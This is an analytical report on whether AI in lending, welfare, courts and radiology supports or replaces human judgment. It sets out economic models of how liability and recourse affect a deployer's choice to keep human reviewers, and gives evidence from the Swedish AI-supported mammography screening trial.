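# Whether AI Supports or Replaces Human Judgment, and How Accountability and Recourse Affect the Outcome

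## What judgment, accountability and recourse mean

Banks, hospitals, courts, welfare agencies and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or support decisions about individual people. Sometimes the software advises a person who then decides. Sometimes its output settles the matter, whether or not a person signs off on it. Researchers disagree about what determines whether AI supports or replaces human judgment. Some expect it to depend on how capable the software is, since an organisation has little reason to keep paying a person whom a machine outperforms. Others think the choices of the deployer (the organisation that uses a system, as opposed to the vendor that built it) matter more, especially who answers for errors and what a wronged person can do about them. People use the terms judgment, accountability and recourse loosely, so this section defines them using the example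 of a loan application.

### Prediction and judgment

Suppose a self-employed courier asks her bank for $10,000 to replace her van. A model trained on past borrowers estimates a 12 per cent chance that she will default. That is a prediction, an estimate of a fact nobody knows yet, and it doesn't settle whether the bank should lend. If the bank earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $6,000 on one that ends in default, lending breaks even at a default risk of about 14 per cent, so the bank approves her loan. If a default loses the bank $9,000, the break-even point falls to 10 per cent and the bank turns her down. Someone has to decide what each outcome is worth and whether she is an exception, perhaps because she missed earlier payments during a hospital stay that is unlikely to recur.

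Three economists, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, built a theory on this split. In the standard account of choice under uncertainty, a decision-maker picks the action *x* that maximises

∫ *u*(*x*, *θ*) d*F*(*θ* | *s*)

where *θ* is the unknown state (she repays or she defaults), *s* is the signal from the model, *F*(*θ* | *s*) gives the probabilities in light of that signal, and *u*(*x*, *θ*) is the payoff of each action in each state. Textbooks treat *u* as known. Agrawal and colleagues assume instead that a person has to discover it, at a cost in time and effort, and they call that process judgment. Machine learning makes *F* cheaper and does not supply *u*. Their own example is card fraud: a bank that knows a payment is fraudulent has nothing to think about, but a bank that is unsure needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer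 and how bad it is to pay a thief.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgment are generally complements, as long as judgment is not too difficult. A forecast lets the bank treat different applicants differently, so it becomes worth working out how to treat each kind. But once someone has worked out the best action for a given situation, a programmer can write it into the software. Agrawal and colleagues guess that machines would then handle the common situations, where the right action is known, and the rarest ones, where nobody can forecast well enough to improve on a default such as refusal. People would handle the situations in between. If that guess is right, the most unusual applicants may never reach a human. In a later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), they argue that better tools may make full automation less likely, because full automation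 requires someone to specify the judgment in advance.

The 2019 model assumes that only humans judge, which is now outdated. A bank can give a language model the courier's file and her letter about the hospital and ask whether she deserves an exception. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, calls this machine evaluation, which means assessing a case against a criterion. He separates it from organisational judgement, which is deciding what grounds matter and what to conclude from them, and from authorisation, which is deciding whether those grounds are enough to act on. Evaluation may become very cheap without the other two becoming cheap. A machine can check ten thousand letters for evidence of temporary hardship, but somebody had to decide that temporary hardship counts. Extra machine checks also add less information than one might hope. Hill cites a study in which nine leading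 language models, acting as judges, together supplied about as much information as two independent votes.

Language models may also make exceptions differently from people. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly influenced the model and sympathy did not, and the same was true of students. Professional judges showed the opposite pattern, and no rewording of the instructions made the model behave like them. GPT-4o is now an old model, and it is far from obvious that sympathy for a defendant should sway a war crimes appeal. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described another experiment. AI models made no mistakes in applying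 the rules on which jurisdiction's law governs a case, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got facts or law wrong. Being ready to depart from a rule and applying it reliably seem to be different skills, and a bank may want both.

Some scholars think judgment involves more than payoffs. In *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, the management scholars Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum (2021) contrast judgment with "reckoning", which means calculating from data towards goals and values that were fixed beforehand. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they hold that a person finds out what matters while examining the situation. The loan officer may start by asking whether the courier can repay, then realise something the bank's table of payoffs didn't cover, which is that without a van she will lose her income, so a refusal would push her into default on her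 existing debts.

An economist could answer that the officer has discovered more of *u*. Agrawal and colleagues think the bank can then store the discovery and apply it to the next courier, but for Moser and colleagues, applying a ready-made standard from outside the case is no longer judgment. Their objection does not depend on machines making mistakes. *Morality and Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, by den Hond and Moser, argues that even error-free and unbiased outputs can change people's norms.

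Their account of AI fits a credit-scoring model better than it fits a language model, which can respond to a consideration that nobody listed in advance. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the criticism to language models, arguing that they only estimate likely text and have no stake in the consequences. That may be right about how these models work, but we can't infer from it whether one would have spotted the problem with the van.

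Judgment can be defined as deciding what to do in a particular case, including what matters, how much it matters and when a rule should not apply. By this definition, an official who applies a cut-off without looking at the case is not exercising judgment. Whether a machine can exercise it is an empirical question.

### Augmentation and substitution

Augmentation is the use of AI in which a person's own assessment still determines the outcome in a meaningful share of cases. In substitution, the system's output determines the outcome, whether or not a person is formally involved. To tell which is happening, one can imagine removing the person, letting every recommendation stand, and counting the outcomes that would change. This is a better guide than job titles.

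Suppose two loan officers each review 1,000 recommendations from a model. The first makes one override, meaning a decision that differs from the model's recommendation. The other 999 applicants would get the same answer without her, so the bank has in effect substituted the model for the officer, even if it tells customers that a human oversees decisions. The second officer overrides 150 recommendations, so the model augments his judgment rather than replacing it. There is no natural line between substitution and augmentation, and 20 overrides would be arguable. The share of applications an officer reviews also matters. If the second officer sees only 2 per cent of the bank's applications and software decides the rest, his 15 per cent override rate changes 3 outcomes per 1,000 applicants.

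The first officer may have agreed with the model 999 times because she has only forty seconds per file, cannot see the data behind the score, has no power to approve anyone below the cut-off, or earns a bonus that depends on speed. Her sign-off is then nominal review, which almost never changes a result because the reviewer lacks time, information, authority or incentive. Nominal review is the main worry about American laws that require a human reviewer in employment decisions. But she may also have studied every file and agreed because the model was right. The bank could find out by adding files with known errors to her queue.

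A high count of changed outcomes does not prove that the decisions are good. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer took part. Unless the two groups of cases were very different, the reviewers changed many outcomes, but the agency still made many wrong accusations.

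The removal test has a deeper fault, which is that it holds the system fixed while it takes the person away. A bank that knows an officer must explain each refusal across a desk may buy a model that lists its main factors, or drop a variable she would be embarrassed to defend. Those effects come before the first application and no override count will show them. There are also reasons to keep a person that have little to do with changing results. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human in the loop:

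- correcting errors, including bias and failures to fit the individual case
- keeping the system resilient, or stopping it in an emergency
- giving reasons for decisions
- protecting the dignity of the people affected
- bearing liability or censure
- standing in as proof that something has been done, or for human values
- slowing the process down
- preserving a job
- linking the system to its users

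Someone whose job is to halt lending if the model breaks down might change nothing for years, so she would score zero on the test.

### Accountability

A human in the loop sometimes serves mainly to take the blame. In August 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system had let helmsmen transfer steering control without realizing it, and the indicator showing which station was steering was too small for them to notice. According to Crootof and colleagues, the Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. Nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology faced any known consequences.

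Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the courier's loan, the actor is the bank, and the forum could be a regulator, a court or an ombudsman. If the bank publishes its model's error rates on a website, it is being transparent, but publishing them does not oblige it to answer anyone's questions. Consequences need not follow every time, since for Bovens the possibility of them separates being held to account from merely providing information. They need not be formal either, as many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get people redress.

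Bovens also observes that actors who expect a bad verdict often adjust their behavior beforehand. Any claim that accountability shapes the use of AI depends heavily on this anticipation. A bank that expects a regulator to ask how its officers review refusals has a reason to give those officers time and authority before anyone complains.

Finding the actor is often the hard part. A vendor may have trained the model, a credit bureau supplied the file, a committee chosen the cut-off, and an officer clicked "refuse". Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, or its head, or any member, or each individual in proportion to their part. He finds the last option the most morally defensible, but it requires the forum to work out who did what, and the person closest to the decision may have had little say over the system. Holding the deployer responsible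 as a body avoids the need to divide responsibility among individuals.

### Recourse

Recourse is what the courier can do for herself, since a regulator can fine the bank for a faulty model without getting her a van. It has five steps: she learns of the decision (notice), gets the reasons, contests it, has someone decide it again, and obtains a remedy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a similar test of whether an affected person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense.

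Suppose the model gave her a low score because her credit file contains a default by another woman with the same name. If all five steps are in place, the bank writes to tell her that it has refused the loan because of the default. She sends proof that the debt is not hers, and an officer with the power to approve the loan reviews her application. The bank then makes the loan and has her credit file corrected.

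A loan applicant can't seek recourse without notice of the decision and how it was made. She may assume that her application is still pending, or accept a higher interest rate without knowing that a score produced it.

If the letter arrives without reasons, she can complain but won't know what to dispute. She will probably send payslips, even though her income wasn't the reason for the refusal. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) argues that a job applicant who hears only that an opaque system rejected her likewise "has nothing to challenge". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that American law requires lenders to state specific reasons for refusing credit. The federal consumer finance regulator once interpreted this to mean that lenders couldn't use a model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining a refusal. It withdrew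 that guidance in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons is still in the statute.

Computer scientists often favour counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far these help a person contest a decision. If the bank tells the courier "You would have qualified with $4,000 more income", she learns how to pass next year, but not that the bank has mixed her up with somebody else. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) therefore also asks for the data the model used about her, a chance to add information, a limited number of trial queries to the model, and disclosure of predictive multiplicity, where equally good models would disagree about her case.

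Suppose instead that the bank's reasons show her exactly what went wrong, but she can't contest the decision because the only address on the letter is a mailbox nobody reads. European data protection law grants a right to contest certain automated decisions and obtain human intervention, but *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that this right applies only when the decision is based "solely" on automated processing. A reviewer who changes 1 decision in 1,000 could therefore fail to help her and also deprive her of this right, if the bank persuades a court that his signature counts as human involvement.

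A fresh decision has to allow for a different result. If the bank accepts her appeal but runs the same model on the same file, she gets the same 12 per cent. Review by an officer who can see the score but cannot correct the file or depart from the score is not much better.

She may win her challenge and still get no remedy. The bank might agree after eight months that the default was never hers, when she has already sold the business, and leave the false entry in place for the next lender to find. If reversing a refusal costs the bank no more than making the loan it should have made at the start, the bank has little reason to fix the name-matching that caused the mistake.

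## The argument that deployment choices matter more than capability

Suppose the bank's model becomes better than its loan officers at predicting who will default. If deployment matters more than capability, the bank could still either let the model refuse applicants without anyone reading their files, or let it clear the routine files so that officers have an hour for a case like the courier's. Its choice would then depend less on the model's accuracy than on wages, taxes, regulators and what the bank's mistakes cost it.

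That claim has three premises:

1. One level of capability permits both augmentation and substitution.
2. Institutions choose between the two.
3. Who bears the cost of errors strongly affects what they choose.

Economists have argued for years about whether anyone can steer AI towards augmentation. Most focus on wages rather than judgment, and liability for errors is only a small part of their debate.

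### The case for steering

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed to call a machine intelligent if its answers could pass for a person's. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that this goal has led researchers, managers and governments to put too much effort into imitating people. A worker loses bargaining power when a machine that imitates her can replace her, but a machine that does things no person can do makes her more useful, and she can insist on a share of what they produce together. The "trap" is a society in which most people have lost their economic power and, with it, the political power to regain any of it.

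Part of the argument is about who owns knowledge. An experienced loan officer knows which hardship stories tend to be true, and the bank can't use that knowledge without paying her and, to some extent, listening to her. Once the bank has trained a model on ten years of her decisions, the bank owns a copy of that knowledge and can use it in every branch.

Brynjolfsson thinks incentives favour replacement even where augmentation would produce more. Researchers like to copy human skills because they already know the task is possible. Managers can swap a machine in for one task and measure the saving, whereas reorganising a business around a new tool is slow and hard to test. American tax law also favours replacement. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on income from work and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains, and a company without employees pays no payroll tax. Companies also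 don't bear the cost of the harm that unemployment does to the towns around them.

His example of the better path is Amazon, which could have put robot cashiers in bookshops but instead built a new kind of shop with a far larger selection and customer reviews. Booksellers who lost their jobs as a result might not call that augmentation. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) also questions the example, and argues that the distinction between automation and augmentation is vague and that researchers have done too little to test it.

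In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) try to make the distinction more precise. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skill and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Few technologies clearly qualify. An electric cable stripper makes an electrician faster but may also lower the price of her work. A robot that installs cable makes her expertise obsolete. Fibre optics and building sensors created work that required new expertise, and only this sort of technology counts as pro-worker without reservation.

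Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI could be used more to support people than it is now. One of their two reasons is that a replacement has to be nearly flawless, while an adviser can make many mistakes and still be useful, much as a stethoscope helps a doctor diagnose better. This is an argument about capability, and it gets weaker as the software gets more reliable.

The other reason is stronger. If a firm's specialists can bargain for pay well above what they would earn elsewhere, its managers may replace them with software that does the job somewhat worse, provided the saving on pay exceeds the value of the lost output. Managers in conflict with a union have a similar motive. So a firm may replace people with machines that are no better at the work, which is hard to explain if capability determines what firms automate.

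Acemoglu extends the argument in a July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). He expects that AI will be able to take over less than 5 per cent of work completely in the next ten years, and calls it a mistake to force a very different kind of intelligence to mimic ours. If his forecast turned out to be far too low, the case for steering AI would become more urgent.

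None of this shows that liability for errors matters. Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine areas for policy, including taxes, antitrust, worker voice and occupational licensing, but none of the headings concerns who is liable when a system gets a decision wrong.

### Automation for one worker, augmentation for another

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, reply that automating one person's task can widen what many other people can do. In their model a product needs two tasks in equal amounts, so output is

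*Y* = min(*y*₁, *y*₂)

where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the amounts of each task that workers or machines complete. Task 1 requires a rare skill, and anyone can do task 2. Dividing the two between different workers loses some output to poor coordination, and if that loss is large enough, firms without AI hire only skilled people and have them do both. When software takes over task 1, firms can hire anybody for task 2.

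In a hypothetical example, 100 skilled and 200 unskilled workers could each earn $60 a day elsewhere. A skilled worker doing both tasks produces $100 a day, so her pay is between $60 and $100. When software does the skilled task, any worker produces $84 a day, after the cost of the software and the loss from coordination. If firms compete for all 300 workers, everyone earns $84. The unskilled workers gain $24 each, a skilled worker who was earning $100 loses $16, and total daily pay rises from at most $22,000 to $25,200.

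Without the 200 unskilled workers, nobody would gain. Skilled workers would suffer even if firms didn't buy the software, because the threat of buying it would weaken the workers' position in pay negotiations. Agrawal and colleagues accept that this case, in which every worker has the skill that the software copies, could be called a Turing Trap.

Their real-world example is the London taxi. Most drivers studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Phone maps then gave everyone the same ability, and taxi drivers' wages fell. But the maps also let millions of other people drive for a living. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber. This comparison favours Uber because it counts people rather than hours.

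It also barely addresses judgment. A driver who follows a phone's route makes fewer decisions than one who knows the streets, even if she would never have got the work without the phone. A good credit model might let a branch clerk approve loans that used to need a specialist. That gives the clerk a bigger job, but she exercises more judgment only if she is free to overrule the score.

Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, applies the same reasoning to the newer proposal. Expertise pays well partly because it is scarce, so tools that spread it tend to reduce its value, and Acemoglu and colleagues therefore hesitate to call such tools pro-worker. Gans points out that, by that logic, mass literacy was a doubtful policy because it was bad for the few who could already read. He adds that nobody can reliably predict which tools will help workers, and that the proposed policies don't follow from any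 clear account of a market failure.

Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, goes further and argues that the economy determines how AI affects labour. Automation makes a service cheaper, and people may then buy so much more of it that the industry needs more workers than before. If software halved the cost of processing a loan and applications tripled, the bank might hire more loan officers. Their review could still be nominal, with each officer clicking through a thousand recommendations a day. Employment is therefore a poor guide to whether people still exercise judgment.

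These critics partly help the argument about deployment, because if an engineer can't tell from a system whether it will support people or replace them, something outside the system must make the difference. But Tadepalli attributes the difference to consumer demand, which no single bank or agency chooses, and that weakens the argument.

### Does one level of capability permit both uses?

Acemoglu and colleagues compare two pieces of software. A start-up developed the first, Empowerment Companion, with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. It is an AI assistant for cleaners that turns work orders into prompts for each worker, explains how to remove a stubborn stain, and uses computer vision to check the finished job. The second is Amazon Flex, an app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two are technologically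 similar, and write that the difference "is intention rather than technology".

It is only a guess, since they did not compare the code. They also admit that they can't say which design works better, or whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex. The example is therefore better evidence that both uses are possible than that the supportive one will last.

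Patent examination is a clearer case because the tool stays the same. The US patent office has an AI search feature that finds documents similar to those an examiner has already marked as relevant, reducing a search from hours to seconds. By June 2024, almost 80 per cent of examiners had used at least one of the office's AI search features. The software supports examiners' judgment if the office lets them spend the saved time comparing inventions more closely, but if it raises their quotas instead, they may do the same work faster or start accepting whatever the search returns.

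The premise can't hold at every level of capability. It wouldn't be sensible to let a model that is wrong half the time decide alone, though an officer might find it useful as a prompt. At the other extreme, if every human change made the result worse, keeping reviewers would mean accepting more errors. Organisations have the most choice in between, where a system is good enough to run alone and a person can still improve on it. The width of that range has to be measured, as researchers have done in radiology.

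### Do institutions really choose?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-known argument that people have time to choose how AI is deployed. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products from it, and the spread of those products through society. A language model is a method and an AI code editor is a product, which people then have to adopt and change how they work to use. Narayanan stresses that there is a big gap between models and products, and that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

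Institutions and regulators slow the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in uses where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do. They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI by specifying what it should do, monitoring it and checking the results. If they are right, hospitals, banks and agencies will gradually decide how much authority a system gets.

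Acemoglu's essay illustrates the lag with Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a speech recognition program that reached 95 per cent accuracy in 1997. Consumers got almost nothing from the technology for two decades because of corporate takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to conclude from AI's gradual effects that it resembles past technologies and that people can control it without technical breakthroughs. The effects may be gradual only at first. Slow adoption also gives an organisation time to choose, but the organisation may still choose carelessly. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, let inaccurate software accuse people of fraud on its own. A hospital needs approval for many of the devices it uses, but a benefits office can often start using new software whenever it likes.

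Evidence from India suggests that deployment choices are one factor among several. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) sorts jobs by what most determines AI's effect on them. In routine call-centre work, the main factor is cost. A human agent costs roughly 8 to 20 rupees a minute and a managed voice system 4 to 9, and a modest language model is good enough for password resets. In statutory audits, the law requires an accountant to sign. In courtroom advocacy, people remain in charge because the software can't yet do the work. Some companies automated customer service and then reversed the decision because the quality was poor.

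Ravindran and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the categories, so the examples can't show how common each category is. Still, a call centre that pays more than twice as much per minute for people as for software has little real choice, especially if its competitors have already switched. Competition could narrow the choice for many more organisations as AI improves.

Organisations also choose within limits that someone else sets. In an exchange with Gans in October 2026, Acemoglu argued that if AI will shape a democratic society's future, democratic institutions should decide its direction. The two disagree about method. Acemoglu wants to confine AI to safe uses in advance. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, answers that this would stop people from experimenting, and that society can deal with AI's faults after they appear, as it has learned to do with people's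 faults. But society relies heavily on courts, complaints and dismissal to deal with people's faults, so waiting for harm works only if those who could have prevented it face consequences.

### Who pays for errors

A model of task allocation from July 2026 shows how the cost of errors could tip the decision. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, assume an organisation that gives each task to whichever person or AI system is cheapest once it has counted risk. It prefers the AI system if

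*C*′ + *λR*′ < *C* + *λR*

where *C* is the direct cost, *R* is the risk of the assignment, *λ* is how much the organisation cares about risk, and a prime marks the AI system. For people, risk covers errors, absence and turnover. For AI it is a weighted sum of unreliability, legal exposure and damage to reputation.

Suppose a loan officer costs $40 a file and a model costs $10, while risk adds $5 to the officer's cost and $33 to the model's. The officer's total is $45 and the model's is $43, so the bank gives the model every file. If a new regulation adds $3 of legal risk to the model, its total rises to $46 and the bank gives every file back to the officer. Because total cost is a simple sum, it is best to give all of any one task to either the officer or the model, unless the totals tie or a rule requires a minimum human share. A small change in liability could therefore shift all the work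 from one to the other.

That rule is close to arithmetic. The model's predictions about which workers are most at risk need stronger assumptions:

- The cost of extra capability rises no faster for AI than the cost of extra skill does for people.
- The cost of training a system, spread over all its uses, shrinks towards zero as the number of uses grows.
- The cost of filling higher management positions climbs no more steeply for AI than for people.

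Banerjee and colleagues present these as assumptions with some supporting evidence, and say they may fail in a given organisation. They also take the number of uses and the size of the risks as given. This is the main gap on accountability, because *R*′ is just a number, and nothing in the model connects it to whether an injured person can complain. The model also treats a person and a machine as alternatives, so it cannot represent a reviewer who improves the machine's decisions.

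### When is a reviewer worth the cost?

The following model is this report's own and serves only as an illustration. It derives the risk from errors and recourse, and compares AI alone (subscript A) with AI plus a human reviewer (subscript H). Let *c* be the cost of handling a case, *e* the share of cases that end in a wrong decision, *r* the chance that a wronged person obtains a remedy, and *L* what that remedy costs the deployer. The expected cost of a case is

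AI alone: c_A + e_A × r × L

AI plus reviewer: c_H + e_H × r × L

The deployer keeps the reviewer if the second total is lower, which means

c_H − c_A < (e_A − e_H) × r × L

The left side is what the reviewer adds to the cost of a case, and the right side is what the deployer saves in remedies because the reviewer catches mistakes.

Suppose a reviewer adds $30 per case and cuts the error rate from 10 to 6 per cent, and each remedy costs $5,000. The condition becomes 30 < 0.04 × *r* × 5,000, or *r* > 15 per cent. Over 1,000 cases, the reviewer costs $30,000 and prevents 40 wrong decisions. If 15 per cent of those 40 people would have won a remedy, the deployer avoids six remedies worth $30,000 and breaks even. If only 1 per cent would have won, it saves $2,000 in remedies and has no financial reason to keep the reviewer. If half would have won, it saves $100,000 in remedies.

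The deployer's interest can differ a lot from everyone else's. If each wrong decision does $5,000 of harm to the person concerned, the reviewer prevents $200,000 of harm by preventing 40 of them, nearly seven times what she costs. A deployer that expects only 10 per cent of wronged people to get a remedy would drop her, because keeping her would save it just $20,000, less than she costs. The software is equally accurate in all of these cases.

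The size of the remedy also matters. If the remedy costs the bank less than $750 per person, the reviewer costs more than she saves, even if every wronged person succeeds. Making the refused loan may cost the bank far less than that, or even earn it a profit. Making appeals easier would then do little to make the bank review refusals carefully, unless the bank also owed compensation or a fine.

The error rates reflect AI's capability. The table varies only how often AI makes mistakes without review. It keeps the reviewer's extra cost at $30, the remedy at $5,000 and the error rate with review at 6 per cent.

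| Error rate of AI alone | Errors prevented per 1,000 cases | Chance of a remedy at which the reviewer pays for herself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 340 | about 2% |
| 10% | 40 | 15% |
| 7% | 10 | 60% |
| 6.5% | 5 | never (it would have to be 120%) |
| 6% | 0 | never |

When software is very poor, even weak recourse justifies a reviewer. As the software improves, justifying a reviewer requires stronger recourse, until even a certain remedy is not enough. In practice, better software would probably also lower the error rate with review, so that point might come later than the table suggests, or never if people and machines keep making different mistakes.

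If the reviewer does not reduce errors, the right side of the condition is zero, and the deployer has no liability reason to keep her, however large the remedy. If she makes decisions worse, liability becomes a reason to remove her. Suppose AI alone is wrong in 6 per cent of cases and a reviewer raises that to 8 per cent by overriding good recommendations. With a 50 per cent chance of a $5,000 remedy for each error, she adds $50 per case in expected remedies to the $30. Capability therefore limits the claim about accountability, which can hold only where a person still improves the outcome.

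The deployer controls part of that improvement because it decides how much time and information the reviewer gets. Suppose the bank could instead pay $3 per case for a quick look that prevents 2 errors per 1,000 cases. At a 5 per cent chance of a remedy, the quick look leaves the bank $2.50 worse off per case and the careful review leaves it $20 worse off. If the law requires a human reviewer anyway, a bank that watches its costs will choose the quick look, and customers will get only nominal review.

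A reviewer can also save the deployer more than she costs without correcting any errors. The condition above assumes that her presence does not change the chance of a remedy, but her signature could remove applicants' European right to contest automated decisions. If errors stay at 10 per cent and the chance of a remedy falls from 20 to 10 per cent, the deployer saves $50 per case, more than the reviewer's $30 cost. In that case, liability would lead the deployer to keep a reviewer who leaves wronged applicants worse off.

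A deployer could also respond to expensive errors without hiring a reviewer, though only some of the alternatives preserve human judgment. It could buy better software, make appeals harder, get the vendor to share the cost, or approve more borderline applicants, since people rarely appeal when they get the loan they wanted.

Finally, the model depends on the assumption that everyone agrees on what an error is. This assumption is reasonable when the bank has confused two women with the same name, but whether a hospital stay should excuse the courier's missed payments is a question of judgment. A refusal in such a case counts as an error only if a regulator, ombudsman or court will say so. If none of them will, *e* leaves out the cases in which human judgment might matter most, and the deployer has no liability to avoid.

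## Radiology: software that can read scans, and the doctors who still read them

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind most current AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, mammograms and other medical images. Hinton thought it obvious that software would outperform them within five years, though the Australian magazine Inside Story reports that he allowed it might take ten. Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists than it did in 2016.

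The number of radiologists has grown by about 10 per cent, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay rose 9 per cent in a year to $571,000 in 2025, and a recruitment site counted 7,469 vacancies in May 2026. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, has grown by 55 per cent since 2016, to 400.

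The number of practising radiologists rose 12 per cent between 2010 and 2025, but the population also grew, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Caseloads rose 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. Americans are older, more of them have health insurance, and AI tools have made imaging faster and cheaper, so doctors order more of it. A radiologist who used to work nights in emergency medicine told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he read 150 to 200 studies per shift.

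Hinton said in 2025 that his 2016 remarks were only about image analysis, and that he expects radiologists to work with AI. Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about the software from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction has held up much better than the advice. Software now matches or outperforms most radiologists on some narrow reading tasks.

### What the software does and what the rules require

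Radiology software typically scores a scan for risk, marks suspicious areas or drafts part of the report. One company's product writes the conclusions section and saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. If software takes over part of the reading, they can spend more time on this other work.

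Several rules keep doctors involved in reading scans. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician performs the final read. A hospital that let software issue the report would lose that income even if the software never made a mistake. Regulators also approve products for particular uses, and most approved products support a radiologist rather than work alone.

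Liability is less settled. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41 per cent of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

None of this determines how carefully the doctor looks at the scan. A hospital could meet Medicare's rule with only a nominal review. How much human judgment remains depends on how the hospital divides the work between software and doctors. Researchers in Sweden have tested this division of work on more than 100,000 women.

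### The Swedish breast-screening trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because a second reader catches cancers that the first one misses. This takes a lot of labour, most of it spent on scans of women without cancer, since only about 5 to 7 women in 1,000 turn out to have it. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether software could pick out the scans that need a second reader.

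In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. A program called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans received each score. One radiologist read the scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

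The radiologists could see the score. If a scan scored 8 or more, they read it first without marks, then again with the software's marks on suspicious areas. They had instructions to recall for further tests the women with the highest 1 per cent of scores, except for obvious false alarms. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment.

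A doctor therefore looked at every scan in both groups. If 90 per cent of scans get one reading and 10 per cent get two, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, a cut of 45 per cent. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports an actual cut of 44.2 per cent. So the saving came almost entirely from where the designers set the cut-off, and the software's accuracy determined whether that cut-off was safe.

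| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened, with almost no change in false alarms. Finding more cancers isn't automatically better, because some tumours would never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue.

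The main test was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Many were too small to see at screening, but the readers missed some. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a rate 12 per cent lower in the AI group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept anything up to 20 per cent higher, so AI-supported reading passed. But the 12 per cent difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41), so the trial is not evidence that AI prevents interval cancers.

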